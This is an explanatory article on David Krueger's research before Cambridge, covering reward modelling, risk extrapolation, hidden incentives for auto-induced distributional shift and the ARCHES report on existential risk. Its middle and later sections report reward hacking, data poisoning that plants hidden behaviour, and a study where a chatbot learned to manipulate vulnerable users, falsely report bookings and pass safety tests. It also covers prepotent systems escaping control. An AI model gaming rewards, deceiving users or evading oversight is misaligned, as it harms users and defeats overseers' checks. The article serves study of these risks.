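# David Krueger's research before Cambridge and its influence on the Krueger AI Safety Lab

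## What did David Krueger work on before he went to Cambridge?

David Krueger is a machine learning researcher who works on reducing the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI). From 2021 to 2024 he was an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge, where he led the Krueger AI Safety Lab (KASL). Before that he spent eight years in Montreal at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, to which he has since returned. Much of his research in Montreal was mainstream work on neural networks, so its influence on the Cambridge lab is less obvious than the order of events suggests.

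Krueger took his first degree in mathematics at Reed College, according to *David Krueger*, a short biography by CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that appointed him to an AI chair in 2025. He then trained in deep learning, the study of neural networks with many layers, from 2013 to 2021. Mila's *David Scott Krueger* page lists Yoshua Bengio, Roland Memisevic and Aaron Courville as the researchers he worked with. In his master's thesis, *Designing Regularizers and Architectures for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Krueger, 2016), he developed ways to improve networks that process sequences, one of which gave the best results at the time on a standard speech-recognition test. The thesis was not about safety, but he thanked "the entire AI safety community" in the acknowledgements. In 2018 he was an AI safety intern at the company DeepMind.

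Krueger's doctoral thesis, *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning*, dated December 2021, contains less safety research than its title suggests. It collects four articles: one on memorisation in neural networks, one on a training method called risk extrapolation, and two on representing uncertainty. Krueger (2021) wrote that safety was not his main reason for choosing these projects, although in retrospect he thought all four probably made some progress on it. The thesis includes the papers he wrote directly out of concern about extinction only as summaries in the introduction. These include a proposal for learning rewards from people, a 2020 research agenda with Andrew Critch, and a study of learning systems that gain by changing their own inputs. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* page, written while he was at Cambridge, he nevertheless said that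 he had entered AI because he worried about its effects on society, particularly extinction.

### Rewards, intentions and unfamiliar data

In reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error. A chess program, for instance, sees the board, makes a move, sees the new board, and adjusts its play according to how the games turn out. The reward is a number that measures how well it did: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training pushes the program towards whatever behaviour collects the most reward over time.

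Krueger used "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to behave as its user intends. If a household robot is told "make me a sandwich" and tries to turn its owner into a sandwich, it is misaligned, however skilled it is. He treated high scores on standard tests as good evidence of what a system can do but poor evidence of whether it is aligned.

One reason is the specification problem, a gap between the measure a system is trained to improve and what its designers want. His best-known example is a boat-racing video game that awarded points for passing checkpoints. A program trained to earn those points learned to pass the same checkpoint over and over, crashing as it went, and scored highly without advancing around the course.

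Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. An image classifier trained only on pictures of cows on grass may fail to recognise a cow on a beach, because it has learned to rely on the grass.

### Paying to see the reward

Rewards that depend on human judgement or expensive measurement are costly to supply. In a clinical trial, the reward for a program that chooses treatments is the patient's outcome, which takes medical tests to find out. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) asked how a program should learn when it incurs a penalty each time it observes the reward. Krueger, Jan Leike, Owain Evans and John Salvatier had first presented the work at a workshop in 2016. At each step, the program picks an action and decides whether to observe the reward, which counts towards its total either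 way. It aims to maximise this total minus a fixed penalty, c, for each observation.

The hard part is deciding how much a look is worth, as an example with two slot machines shows. Suppose machine A is known to pay an average of 0.7 a round. Machine B pays either 1 or 0, and the program initially treats every chance of winning from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so its estimate for B is 0.5. A single look at B is worthless because even a win raises the estimate only to 2/3, which is still below 0.7. With two looks, there is a 1/3 chance that both are wins, which would raise the estimate to 3/4 and make switching to B worth an expected 0.05 more in each later round. If 1,000 rounds remain, the average gain from the two looks is about 16.7. At c = 2 the looks cost 4, and playing B twice instead of A gives up another 0.4. A program that values one look at a time would therefore never look at B,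 and would miss an expected profit of about 12.

To avoid that mistake, the program has to value whole sequences of looks, and the number of possible sequences grows quickly. It could stop after a first loss or continue to a third or tenth look, and the best plan depends on every result along the way. An exact solution exists for machines that pay 1 or 0, but the number of situations to consider grows as the number of rounds raised to the power of twice the number of machines. With two unknown machines and 1,000 rounds, that is on the order of a trillion situations.

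Krueger and colleagues fell back on a rule of thumb. The program estimates how many observations it would take for the second-best option to match the best, then multiplies that number by c, the cost of each observation. It keeps observing only while the result is below the loss it expects from committing now, scaled by an adjustable constant. In simulations this rule never quite beat the other methods, but it handled a change in the cost better. The researchers also noted that some observations are useless whatever they cost. Every game of chess begins from the same position, for example, so knowing that position's value cannot improve any move. Methods that valued each situation separately did well in a test with many such unavoidable situations. They did less well in a simpler test, where never observing did remarkably well if observations were expensive. All of these were toy problems,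 and the researchers warned against treating the results as a rigorous comparison.

Schulze and Evans (2018) took the idea further in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, applying a planning method that simulates many possible futures. Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020) extended it to a closely related problem in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, where the program loses some reward each time it observes the state of its surroundings. They reported higher total reward after these deductions than with standard methods.

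Krueger wanted a measure of uncertainty that would work for large neural networks, because a program needs one to estimate how much an observation is worth. According to his thesis, this led him to Bayesian hypernetworks, in which one network generates many plausible settings for another. These had trouble representing several distinct possibilities at once, so he and his co-authors developed a more flexible technique, neural autoregressive flows. Half of the thesis therefore grew out of a question about human feedback, which is slightly at odds with his remark that safety was not his main reason for choosing the projects.

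### Learning the reward from people

Active reinforcement learning assumes that someone can supply the right reward on request. During his internship at DeepMind, Krueger helped write a broader proposal, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which proposed training a program alongside a reward model. People give feedback on the program's behaviour, for example by saying which of two attempts they prefer. The reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the program trains on the reward model's scores, so people need to judge only a fraction of what the program does.

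The proposal rests on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough. The second is that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. In mathematics, for example, finding a route that visits every point of a large network exactly once can take enormous effort, but checking a proposed route is quick. If the second assumption holds, people can train systems to do things they could not do themselves.

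But some results are too long or too technical for a person to judge unaided, so Leike and colleagues proposed a recursive version, in which systems trained on easier tasks help people to judge harder ones. Their example is a program that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take too long, so the user judges the book with help from assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. People train these assistants by reward modelling too, on jobs simpler than writing a novel. The argument resembles a mathematical induction from one generation of systems to the next, provided each generation is aligned and errors stay small. Leike and colleagues said it was an open question whether errors do stay small. They also noted that if the assistants overlook some aspect of the result, the next system may push that aspect in any direction.

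They listed five problems:

- People may not be able to provide enough feedback at an affordable cost.
- The reward model may be wrong about situations unlike those on which people gave feedback, which is distributional shift again.
- The program may find loopholes in the process that determines its reward (reward hacking).
- Some outcomes, such as injuring a bystander, are so bad that the program has to avoid them without ever trying them.
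- Even with a correct reward model, training may fail to produce the behaviour that the model rewards.

The paper presents the most evidence about loopholes in the reward model. In an earlier experiment on Atari games, researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new program from scratch. The program's scores from the reward model rose while its actual game score collapsed. Continuing to collect human feedback during training helps, because people can correct a loophole once the program has found it. Even so, the paper calls this kind of gaming possibly the greatest weakness of its approach. It also covers only one system serving one user, and sets aside the question of whose preferences should count.

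Of the three lines of work, this one best describes what AI developers went on to do. PoisonBench, a later paper on Mila's list of Krueger's publications, describes learning from human preferences in its abstract as a central part of aligning current language models. It also reports that tampering with the preference data could plant hidden behaviour in such models, and that larger models were not inherently more resistant. Reward hacking also remains a problem. ML Anthology lists a 2026 conference paper, co-written by Krueger's former supervisor Aaron Courville, on reducing it in a system that plays music with people. In his Future of Life Institute statement, Krueger called reward modelling one of the most promising approaches in the short term, though he said it would probably need systems that generalise well to new situations.

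### Training across several environments

The other half of his thesis was about generalisation. In a 2017 paper, Krueger and colleagues found that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before they memorise individual examples, and that well-chosen constraints on training can limit memorisation without harming what the networks learn from real data.

A simple pattern can still be the wrong one, like the grass behind the cow. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), Krueger, Courville and colleagues tried to steer networks away from such patterns by training them on data from several environments. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the examples. Their method adds a penalty when the errors differ between environments:

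objective = sum of the losses + β × variance of the losses

The loss measures how badly the network does in one environment, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When β is zero, the method is the same as ordinary training.

Their main demonstration used handwritten digits coloured red or green. The network had to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but the researchers deliberately mislabelled some, so shape matched the label only 75% of the time. Colour matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test data.

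If the loss is the share of wrong answers, a network that goes by colour has losses of 0.10 and 0.20 in the two training sets, for a sum of 0.30 and a variance of 0.0025. A network that goes by shape has a loss of 0.25 in both, for a sum of 0.50 and no variance. Ordinary training selects the colour network because its sum is lower. Once β exceeds 80, the variance penalty on colour is more than 0.20, and shape has the lower total. The method's name comes from extending the trend in the errors. If the error for colour rises from 10% to 20% as colour becomes less reliable, it will keep rising as the change continues, and it reaches 90% in the test data. The error for shape stays at 25%.

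The measured results were close to this. On the test data, ordinary training got 17.1% of the answers right, risk extrapolation got 68.7%, and invariant risk minimisation, an older method with a similar aim, got 66.9%. But as the authors marked in their table, the settings behind the two higher figures came from tuning on the test data, which nobody preparing for future conditions would have in advance.

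In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed, a suite of tests that allows a stricter comparison, and found that no method reliably beat ordinary training. Krueger's team ran risk extrapolation on four of the suite's datasets, choosing settings from the training environments alone, and the method's advantage disappeared. On coloured digits it scored 52.1%, against 52.0% for ordinary training. DomainBed averages over several choices of test environment, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. On a set of photographs and drawings the scores were 85.8% and 85.7%, and on pictures of office and household objects risk extrapolation did slightly worse, at 66.7% against 67.5%.

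*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proves that equal losses across environments can force a model to rely on the true causes of what it predicts. The proof needs strong assumptions, including that the data contain all of those causes and that prediction is equally hard for every input. When one environment is simply noisier than another, the penalty can even out the losses by making a network worse where it was doing well. The older method did better in the paper's experiments where this happened. Risk extrapolation did better when the mix of inputs also changed between environments, and on two simulated robot tasks.

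People outside the method's own field still used it. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022), for example, presents both of its main variants to engineers. Researchers later improved results on DomainBed with a different method, averaging the weights of several networks fine-tuned from the same starting point. Krueger acknowledged in his thesis that no such method can guarantee that a network will handle new data well without assumptions about how that data will differ from the old.

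## Can a learning algorithm gain by changing the people it serves?

Risk extrapolation deals with changes in the data that come from outside the learning system. A system that acts on people can also cause such changes. Suppose a program picks news articles for a website, and its score is the share of clicks it predicts correctly. It can raise that score by learning more about its readers or by making them more predictable. For example, it could show readers articles on one topic until they lose interest in others, or drive away people whose clicks are hard to predict.

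In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when a learning algorithm would take the second route. They coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" (ADS) for a change in the data caused by the system's own outputs. Designers sometimes want ADS. For example, a program that warns drivers of collisions causes it by preventing some of the crashes it predicts.

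ADS can also do harm without improving any score. In one set of hospital data, patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk from pneumonia, but only because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital relied on a prediction of low risk and gave these patients less care, the prediction would become false.

The news program is an example of the specification problem, because an accuracy score measures how many clicks the program predicts but not how it came to predict them. Learning the reward from people does not necessarily help, since a system can also gain approval by changing what people approve of. Krueger and his co-authors therefore studied the learning algorithm instead of the score.

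### Incentives that exist but have no effect

Their argument depends on three terms. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's score. It is *revealed* if the learning algorithm would learn that behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is *pursued* if the system behaves that way. A hidden incentive is present but not revealed.

If some readers are harder to predict than others, the news program has an incentive to drive those readers away. The incentive stays hidden if training only compares each prediction with the click that follows, because that comparison doesn't measure who comes back the next day. Even a revealed incentive may have no effect, perhaps because it is too difficult to work out which articles drive people away. Machine learning researchers already hide one incentive routinely. They keep test data out of a model's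 training because the model could otherwise score very well by memorising the answers.

Hiding a system's incentive to change people's preferences is different from rewarding the system for keeping those preferences fixed. Krueger and colleagues did not want systems rewarded for keeping preferences fixed, because good arguments and evidence ought to be able to change people's minds. They worried that developers might unknowingly be relying on these incentives staying hidden. An apparently harmless change to the training method could then reveal one, with no change to the score.

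The idea was about two years old by the time the full paper appeared. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, with DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg as a fourth author, presented an earlier version at a 2019 workshop as *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*. A reading group at Cambridge discussed that version in May 2019, two years before Krueger moved there. The speaker, Paolo Bova (2019), gave the example of a program that predicts when someone wants coffee. The program learns that the person drinks coffee in the morning, then starts waking them up when they try to sleep in. The workshop abstract describes one test environment, while the version Krueger and colleagues released under the new title in September 2020 has two tests and a simulated news recommender.

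### Two tests with a loophole

An algorithm might fail to act on an incentive just because the task is too hard. The researchers therefore designed two tests so simple that an algorithm would almost certainly exploit the loophole if the incentive were revealed to it.

In the supervised learning test, the program predicts two random numbers, A and B, at every step. Both have an average of zero, and the program's loss is its squared error, so the best prediction on any single step is zero for both. If each number has a variance of 1, predicting zero gives an average loss of 1 for each, or 2 per step.

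Predicting more than 0.5 for B removes all the variation in A on the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 (the square of 0.5) to the expected error on B. A program that uses this loophole therefore has an expected error of about 2.25 on the first step, but only about 1.25 on each later one, because A is then always zero. Over ten steps the total is about 13.5, compared with 20 for always predicting zero for B. Ordinary training should never produce a program that uses the loophole, since it adjusts the predictions to reduce the error on the current step, where any move away from zero increases the error on B.

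The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did last time:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the agent's reward on the current step by 0.5 and lowers its reward on the next step by 1, whatever it did on the previous step. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates.

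The researchers set the agent to maximise only its current reward, so they want it to defect and count cooperation as a failure. Cooperating in this game means giving up reward now to create better conditions later, just as the news program might sacrifice some accuracy today to get a more predictable readership. An agent that ignores the future should have no reason to do this. Making systems short-sighted should therefore reliably stop them from manipulating their own inputs, and the tests check whether it does.

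### How an outer layer of training finds the loophole

Meta-learning puts an outer learning process around one or more inner ones and adjusts or selects them by their results. The researchers mainly used population-based training, a method that Max Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017. It works as follows:

1. Many copies of a learner train side by side for a set number of steps, called the interval.
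2. The outer process measures how well each one is doing at the end of the interval.
3. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%.
4. It makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate, and the cycle starts again.

Developers can use this to find good training settings. But it copies what the successful learners have learned as well as their settings, so it can also spread a behaviour that the inner training would never have favoured.

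This can happen when the outer process works over a longer period than the inner one. In a large population, one learner might by chance predict 0.6 for B. Its inner training pushes that prediction back towards zero. But if the outer process compares the learners before the prediction has fallen far, that learner has a lower total error than the others, because A has stopped varying. The outer process then copies it.

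This cannot be the whole explanation, because population-based training also failed when the interval was a single step. The researchers suggested that population-based training was picking up a correlation between an agent's current and previous actions. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it tends to earn 0, while a habitual defector earns −0.5. Selecting agents on current reward alone can therefore favour cooperators.

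An example adapted from the paper's appendix shows why defection does not simply take over. Five agents are cooperating and each earning 0 when one switches to defection. It earns 0.5, so the outer process replaces one of the cooperators with a copy of it. On the next step, the new defector earns 0.5 because the agent it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector earns −0.5. One step later, both defectors earn −0.5 while the three cooperators still earn 0, so the outer process starts replacing the defectors with copies of the cooperators.

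The results matched these expectations. Without meta-learning, the standard algorithms passed both tests and almost never used the loophole. With population-based training and large populations, they often failed. Failures were more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner worth copying, and with shorter intervals, which give the outer process more chances to copy it.

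Krueger and colleagues ran an experiment on each of the two explanations to separate them. In one, they replaced population-based training with an outer process that maximised total reward over the interval. Agents learned to cooperate only when the interval was longer than one step, which supports the explanation based on a longer period.

For the correlation, they used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action brings, with no meta-learning and no weight on future rewards. If the agent's previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the agent would defect. But an agent that usually repeats its previous move mostly gets 0 when it cooperates and −0.5 when it defects.

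In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. It occasionally defected, and each time it earned 0.5, which raised its estimate for defection. Once that estimate exceeded its estimate for cooperation, it defected repeatedly, earned −0.5, and soon went back to cooperating. The two estimates stayed close together, at around −0.07.

In a larger set of 30 runs, which included the first five, the Q-learning agent failed in only ten. These failures also depended on a special starting point, in which the researchers gave the agent an invented memory of defecting and losing 0.5, and set its previous move to cooperation. Without this setup, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a nominally short-sighted algorithm can act as if it cared about the future, but not that this is common.

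### Moving learners between environments

The paper proposes a remedy called context swapping. The researchers run several copies of the environment and move each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner that makes a sacrifice to improve its environment then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. Since population-based training compares learners with one another, helping another learner makes a learner less likely to be copied. If there are more environments than steps between rounds of copying, no learner returns to the same environment before the next round.

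In both tests this brought the unwanted behaviour down to nearly the level of ordinary training. It also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation in any run. The main exception was a population of ten learners with copying after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

### A simulated news site

The recommender simulation was meant to show what a revealed incentive might do outside a two-option game. It has ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the program chooses an article for the top position, and the reader clicks on something according to their interests. The program is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks.

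The reader's type then becomes more interested in the kind of article shown. This change represents the finding that people judge a claim to be more accurate if they have seen it before. The type also becomes more or less likely to visit the site, depending on how interesting it found the article. So the program can change both what its readers like and which types of reader visit.

The researchers ran 20 trials of 20 programs each, with and without population-based training. With this training, the programs became accurate sooner, and both the mix of readers and their interests changed faster. The interests also changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of reader was left.

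A more accurate program might change its readers more just by doing its intended job well, so the researchers also compared programs with the same accuracy. Population-based training was associated with more drift than ordinary training above about 60% accuracy, but with less drift below that level. They concluded that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive. If that is right, a test on a weak system could miss a problem that appears once the system improves.

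Context swapping did not work on the news site. With population-based training, it made no significant difference to the drift, and without it, context swapping mainly slowed learning. Krueger and his coauthors had not thought the method suited this setting, because the copies of the readership change in different ways and the best recommendation for one may be wrong for another. This is a serious limitation, since the news site resembles the systems they were worried about much more than the two tests do.

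The simulation is also weak evidence about real news sites. The researchers built the drift into it and called it an "extremely crude representation of reality". They measured how much meta-learning added to the drift. The pattern held only if the reader types started out in roughly equal numbers and the mix of readers changed faster than their interests. They did not claim that hidden incentives were the main cause of filter bubbles or the spread of fake news.

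The method is the contribution that carries over best. Its tests show that two algorithms with the same objective can behave in opposite ways, and they give developers an easy way to check for this. In his thesis the following year, Krueger listed managing incentives among the research areas that could help people specify what they want from AI. He listed unit tests and incentive analysis among those that could give people justified confidence in a system.

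### Chatbots that learn which users to manipulate

Chatbots have made the concern more concrete. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) noted that training on human approval could give a language model an incentive to control the feedback it receives. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot trains on ratings from its own users. They cited ADS as one of several ways to describe the problem.

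The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies as those users might. Training then made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and when a booking system failed, it told users that their tickets were booked.

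At first every simulated user could be won over in this way, which is unrealistic, so for the therapy conversations the researchers tried a population in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the information did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after training on user feedback.

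Such selective behaviour is hard to detect. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Mixing safety examples into the training data, even as 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm but improved the chatbot's test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

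That last result closely resembles the news program that drives away difficult readers, since in both cases the system scores better by changing the task. Something similar happened when users asked for advice. Simulated users who took a harmful action, such as trying smoking, had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledged that this setup was unrealistic.

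The therapy result is further from ADS. Each conversation consisted of a single reply, so the chatbot only had to learn which users would approve of which replies and did not have to change anyone. The researchers also trained it directly on approval, so the incentive was not hidden and meta-learning was not needed to reveal it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that language models can learn to exploit the people who rate them, but much weaker evidence for the 2020 paper's distinctive claim that an apparently harmless change of algorithm can turn a well-behaved system into a manipulative one.

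The study also did not confirm that looking further ahead makes manipulation worse. Williams and colleagues saw no significant increase in harm when they trained over as many as ten steps of conversation, compared with one or two. They attributed this to unstable training and predicted, but did not show, that better methods would make manipulation more effective.

None of these experiments involved real users. Repeatedly releasing a manipulative chatbot to collect ratings would have been expensive and ethically difficult. The researchers pointed to a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead real people about whether answers to factual and programming questions were correct. They also cited two earlier studies of recommender systems, which found incentives to influence users in harmful ways. Wen's study is the most direct evidence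 of the three that the problem extends beyond simulations, but it concerns mistaken judgements about particular answers, not lasting changes in what people want.

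## What did the two 2020 reports ask researchers and companies to do?

In 2020 Krueger also co-wrote two reports much wider in scope than his work on hidden incentives, which dealt with what one learning system might do to its users. In one, he and the mathematician Andrew Critch asked AI researchers to think about how their projects affect humanity's chances of survival. In the other, he and 58 co-authors asked AI companies and governments to make it easier for outsiders to check what developers say about their systems.

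### Prepotent AI

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) asked which technical research might reduce the risk of AI causing human extinction. They took that possibility seriously but did not try to show that it is likely. They chose extinction over catastrophe in general because it is a fairly concrete outcome that almost everyone wants to avoid. They argued that if it happens within a century, people will almost certainly have caused it. Humanity has survived natural threats for 100 centuries. Given that record, Laplace's law of succession, a simple rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, puts the risk of natural extinction in the next century at 1 in 102, or about 1%.

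Their central concept is prepotent AI, which meets two conditions:

- Its deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, farming and industry included.
- No group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if all of them agreed to try. Redirecting it does not count as stopping it.

Prepotence is different from superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Prepotence depends on a system's effects, so a system could be prepotent while being worse than people at most things. It might only need to be better at engineering or manipulating governments, or to copy itself faster than anyone could respond. A virus can kill an animal without being more intelligent than it, because the virus only has to get past the immune system.

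Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system misaligned only if humanity could not survive its deployment. Their argument that this is the likely result unless people work to prevent it, which they call the human fragility argument, goes as follows:

1. People need very specific conditions to live, including breathable air, liquid water, food and a narrow range of temperatures. Machines already operate under the sea, in space and on Mars.
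2. A prepotent system would, by definition, change the Earth on a global scale and in a way that people could not stop.
3. Many different changes would end human life if they went far enough. Each is unlikely, but the chance that at least one happens is much higher.
4. Deploying a prepotent system without any effort to make it safe would therefore probably lead to extinction.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the third step. Suppose survival requires ten conditions, and a system has an independent 10% chance of destroying each one. The chance that it destroys at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If its designers reduce each chance to 0.1%, the combined chance falls to about 1%.

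The argument is weakest where it treats a prepotent system as "arbitrarily generated". Critch and Krueger compare such a system to an arbitrarily generated planet, which people could probably not live on. But developers train AI systems for a purpose, test them and discard many that behave badly. They also need air and water themselves, so they have their own reason to avoid building a system that would threaten either. Critch and Krueger accepted that the risk depends on how much work goes into safety, but said that working out how much would be enough was beyond the scope of their report, so their argument is a reason to be careful but not an estimate of the danger.

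### Five routes and an economy without people

Critch and Krueger sorted the ways that people might deploy an unsurvivable system according to what its developers knew and wanted:

- No single team is responsible for it. One group might publish an algorithm that gives another group's system the ability it lacked.
- The developers do not realise that it is or will become prepotent.
- They know how powerful it is but wrongly believe that it is safe.
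- They recognise the danger, but the system gets out anyway through an accident, a theft or its own actions.
- They release it deliberately, out of indifference, malice or confusion.

The assumption of an arbitrary system is more reasonable for some of these routes than for others. A team that underestimates its system will have planned its safety work for a weaker one. If no team designed the system as a whole, there may have been no overall safety work.

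Their scenario of economic displacement gives an example of a system that nobody designed. It begins with AI gradually replacing human workers, until machines do most of the trading and consuming. Idealistic people who hope to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more open or efficient set up corporations that run themselves. These corporations outcompete the ones that people run. Other self-running corporations move into mining, oil and forestry, and supply the rest with raw materials.

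Eventually the corporations can maintain and expand an economy without any human labour or customers. People then have nothing the corporations need, so they lose the influence that came from trade. The machine economy as a whole can be unstoppable even if no single corporation is prepotent. Its waste and use of resources would endanger people unless the leading corporations agreed to provide something like welfare and environmental protection, for reasons unrelated to what people produce.

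The scenario assumes that machines have already replaced every human institution, when it mainly needs to explain how that would happen. People who lose their jobs can still vote and own shares, and governments can tax or close a company whose products they do not need. Critch and Krueger concluded that society needs ways to keep people economically relevant. Krueger returned to this theme five years later in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

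### From one user to many

ARCHES describes the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand tasks to systems. This lets Critch and Krueger discuss the risks without assuming that a system has beliefs or desires. They distinguish four kinds, always giving the number of people first:

| Kind | Who delegates to what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One person to one system | Someone using a personal assistant |
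| Single/multi | One person to several systems | A manager running a team of AI agents |
| Multi/single | Several people to one system | A committee overseeing a shared system |
| Multi/multi | Several people to several systems | Rival firms whose trading programs meet in a market |

An institution can count as one person if it is united enough. In every case, people need three capacities. Comprehension means understanding how a system works and what it will do, instruction means telling it what to do, and control means being able to stop or override it when the other two fail. Similarly, a chief executive needs to know what an employee can do, explain the job, and be able to cancel the employee's building pass.

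Most technical work on catastrophic risk had dealt with single/single delegation. Critch and Krueger argued that single/single delegation would not last once someone had a powerful system that worked. Its creators might disagree about how to use it, and they would have a financial reason to sell copies. Outsiders would want a share of control, and other research groups would try to build their own systems. A breakthrough in serving one user could therefore lead to many systems interacting before anyone had prepared for it.

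The prediction has held up so far, at least for weaker systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to competing models, and other developers publish models that anyone can copy.

### Research directions and their side effects

Critch and Krueger described 29 research directions and considered how each might do harm. They wrote that leaving out every direction with possible side effects would have produced "a very empty document". One of the 29, preference learning, includes the reward modelling that Krueger had worked on at DeepMind.

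*Transparency and explainability* would help developers see what a system is doing before they release it. It could also help them build more complicated systems. If the methods then stopped working as systems approached prepotence, people would be in more danger than before. Explanations can also mislead, because training a system to give explanations that people find convincing rewards it for deceiving them whenever it has made a mistake.

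*Capacity oversight criteria* would specify how much computing power, data or other resources a group can have before outsiders should inspect its work. Building prepotent systems to find this threshold would be unsafe, so Critch and Krueger suggested starting with games and measuring how much extra computing power one program needs to dominate another. But such experiments might favour systems that are good at dominating, and malicious groups could learn from published results what to acquire. Developers might also stay just below a published limit.

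*Human-compatible equilibria* are economic and social roles in which nobody has much reason to replace a person with a machine. The idea builds on program equilibrium, a concept from game theory. Two players each submit a program to play for them, and the programs are in equilibrium if neither player would want to swap theirs after seeing the other's. To apply this to a person, researchers would need a program that accurately predicts the person's behavior, and would then check whether that program is in equilibrium with the AI system.

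People are at a disadvantage here because they are slower and nobody can read their minds. Critch had shown in 2019 that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma by proving things about each other. Machines might therefore trust one another and leave people out. The stated side effect is that the same research could help produce groups of machines that work very well together but badly with humans.

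### Would ordinary institutions be enough?

Critch and Krueger themselves set out the optimistic reply that if each system does what its user wants, people might be able to manage the rest through existing institutions. As examples, they cited the 1987 agreement between governments to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, reached 14 years after scientists discovered the problem, and the internet's basic protocols, which engineers developed without any formal hierarchy. For the pessimistic view, they cited the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which competing firms' trading algorithms contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices. They did not predict which view would prove right, but thought it wise to prepare for the pessimistic one.

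Critch (2020) took a firmer position that November in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. Critch scored ten fields on how much they help to prevent extinction, and called the scores entirely subjective. Interpretability and accountability got 8 out of 10, and computational social choice, the study of algorithms for group decisions, got 7. Preference learning and robustness to unfamiliar data got 1 each. Those two fields include reward modelling and risk extrapolation, so Krueger's co-author had ranked much of Krueger's own research last.

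Critch reasoned that companies need both in order to sell products and would pay for the research anyway. He thought progress would mostly bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving less time to negotiate treaties. He preferred research that shows in advance that companies could meet a future legal requirement, because they then find it harder to dismiss the requirement as impossible. Krueger disagreed with him about the incentives and did not expect them to lead companies to solve even the single/single problem well enough or soon enough.

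Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, objected that more reliable methods could make the released systems safer. Suppose a company releases a system once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10. If research raises reliability from 5 to 7, the company can release the system with a speed of 3 instead of 5, and the public gets a more reliable product. Critch replied that companies base these decisions mainly on reliability and wait until a system is reliable enough, so better methods only lead to an earlier release.

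Christiano also argued that firms and governments could use aligned systems themselves, and that systems representing individuals could take part in markets and democracies. Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful agent does not make society healthier and may speed up its destruction. He wanted systems designed to be transparent and visibly fair to people other than their users. Daniel Filan argued that many public demands for regulation are unjust or ineffective. For example, established companies can shape rules to keep out competitors.

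Two experiments from November 2026 are relevant to this dispute. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues (2026) simulated four settings in which users shared resources, and found that groups did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. This supports Critch's claim that serving each user separately is not enough. However, people also tend to overuse shared resources without AI, and one agent can serve everyone only if they all agree to share it.

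### Making developers' claims checkable

The other report, *Toward Trustworthy AI* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), argued that statements of ethical principle were not enough to earn public trust. It recommended that developers make claims specific enough to check against evidence, and that outsiders have the means to check them.

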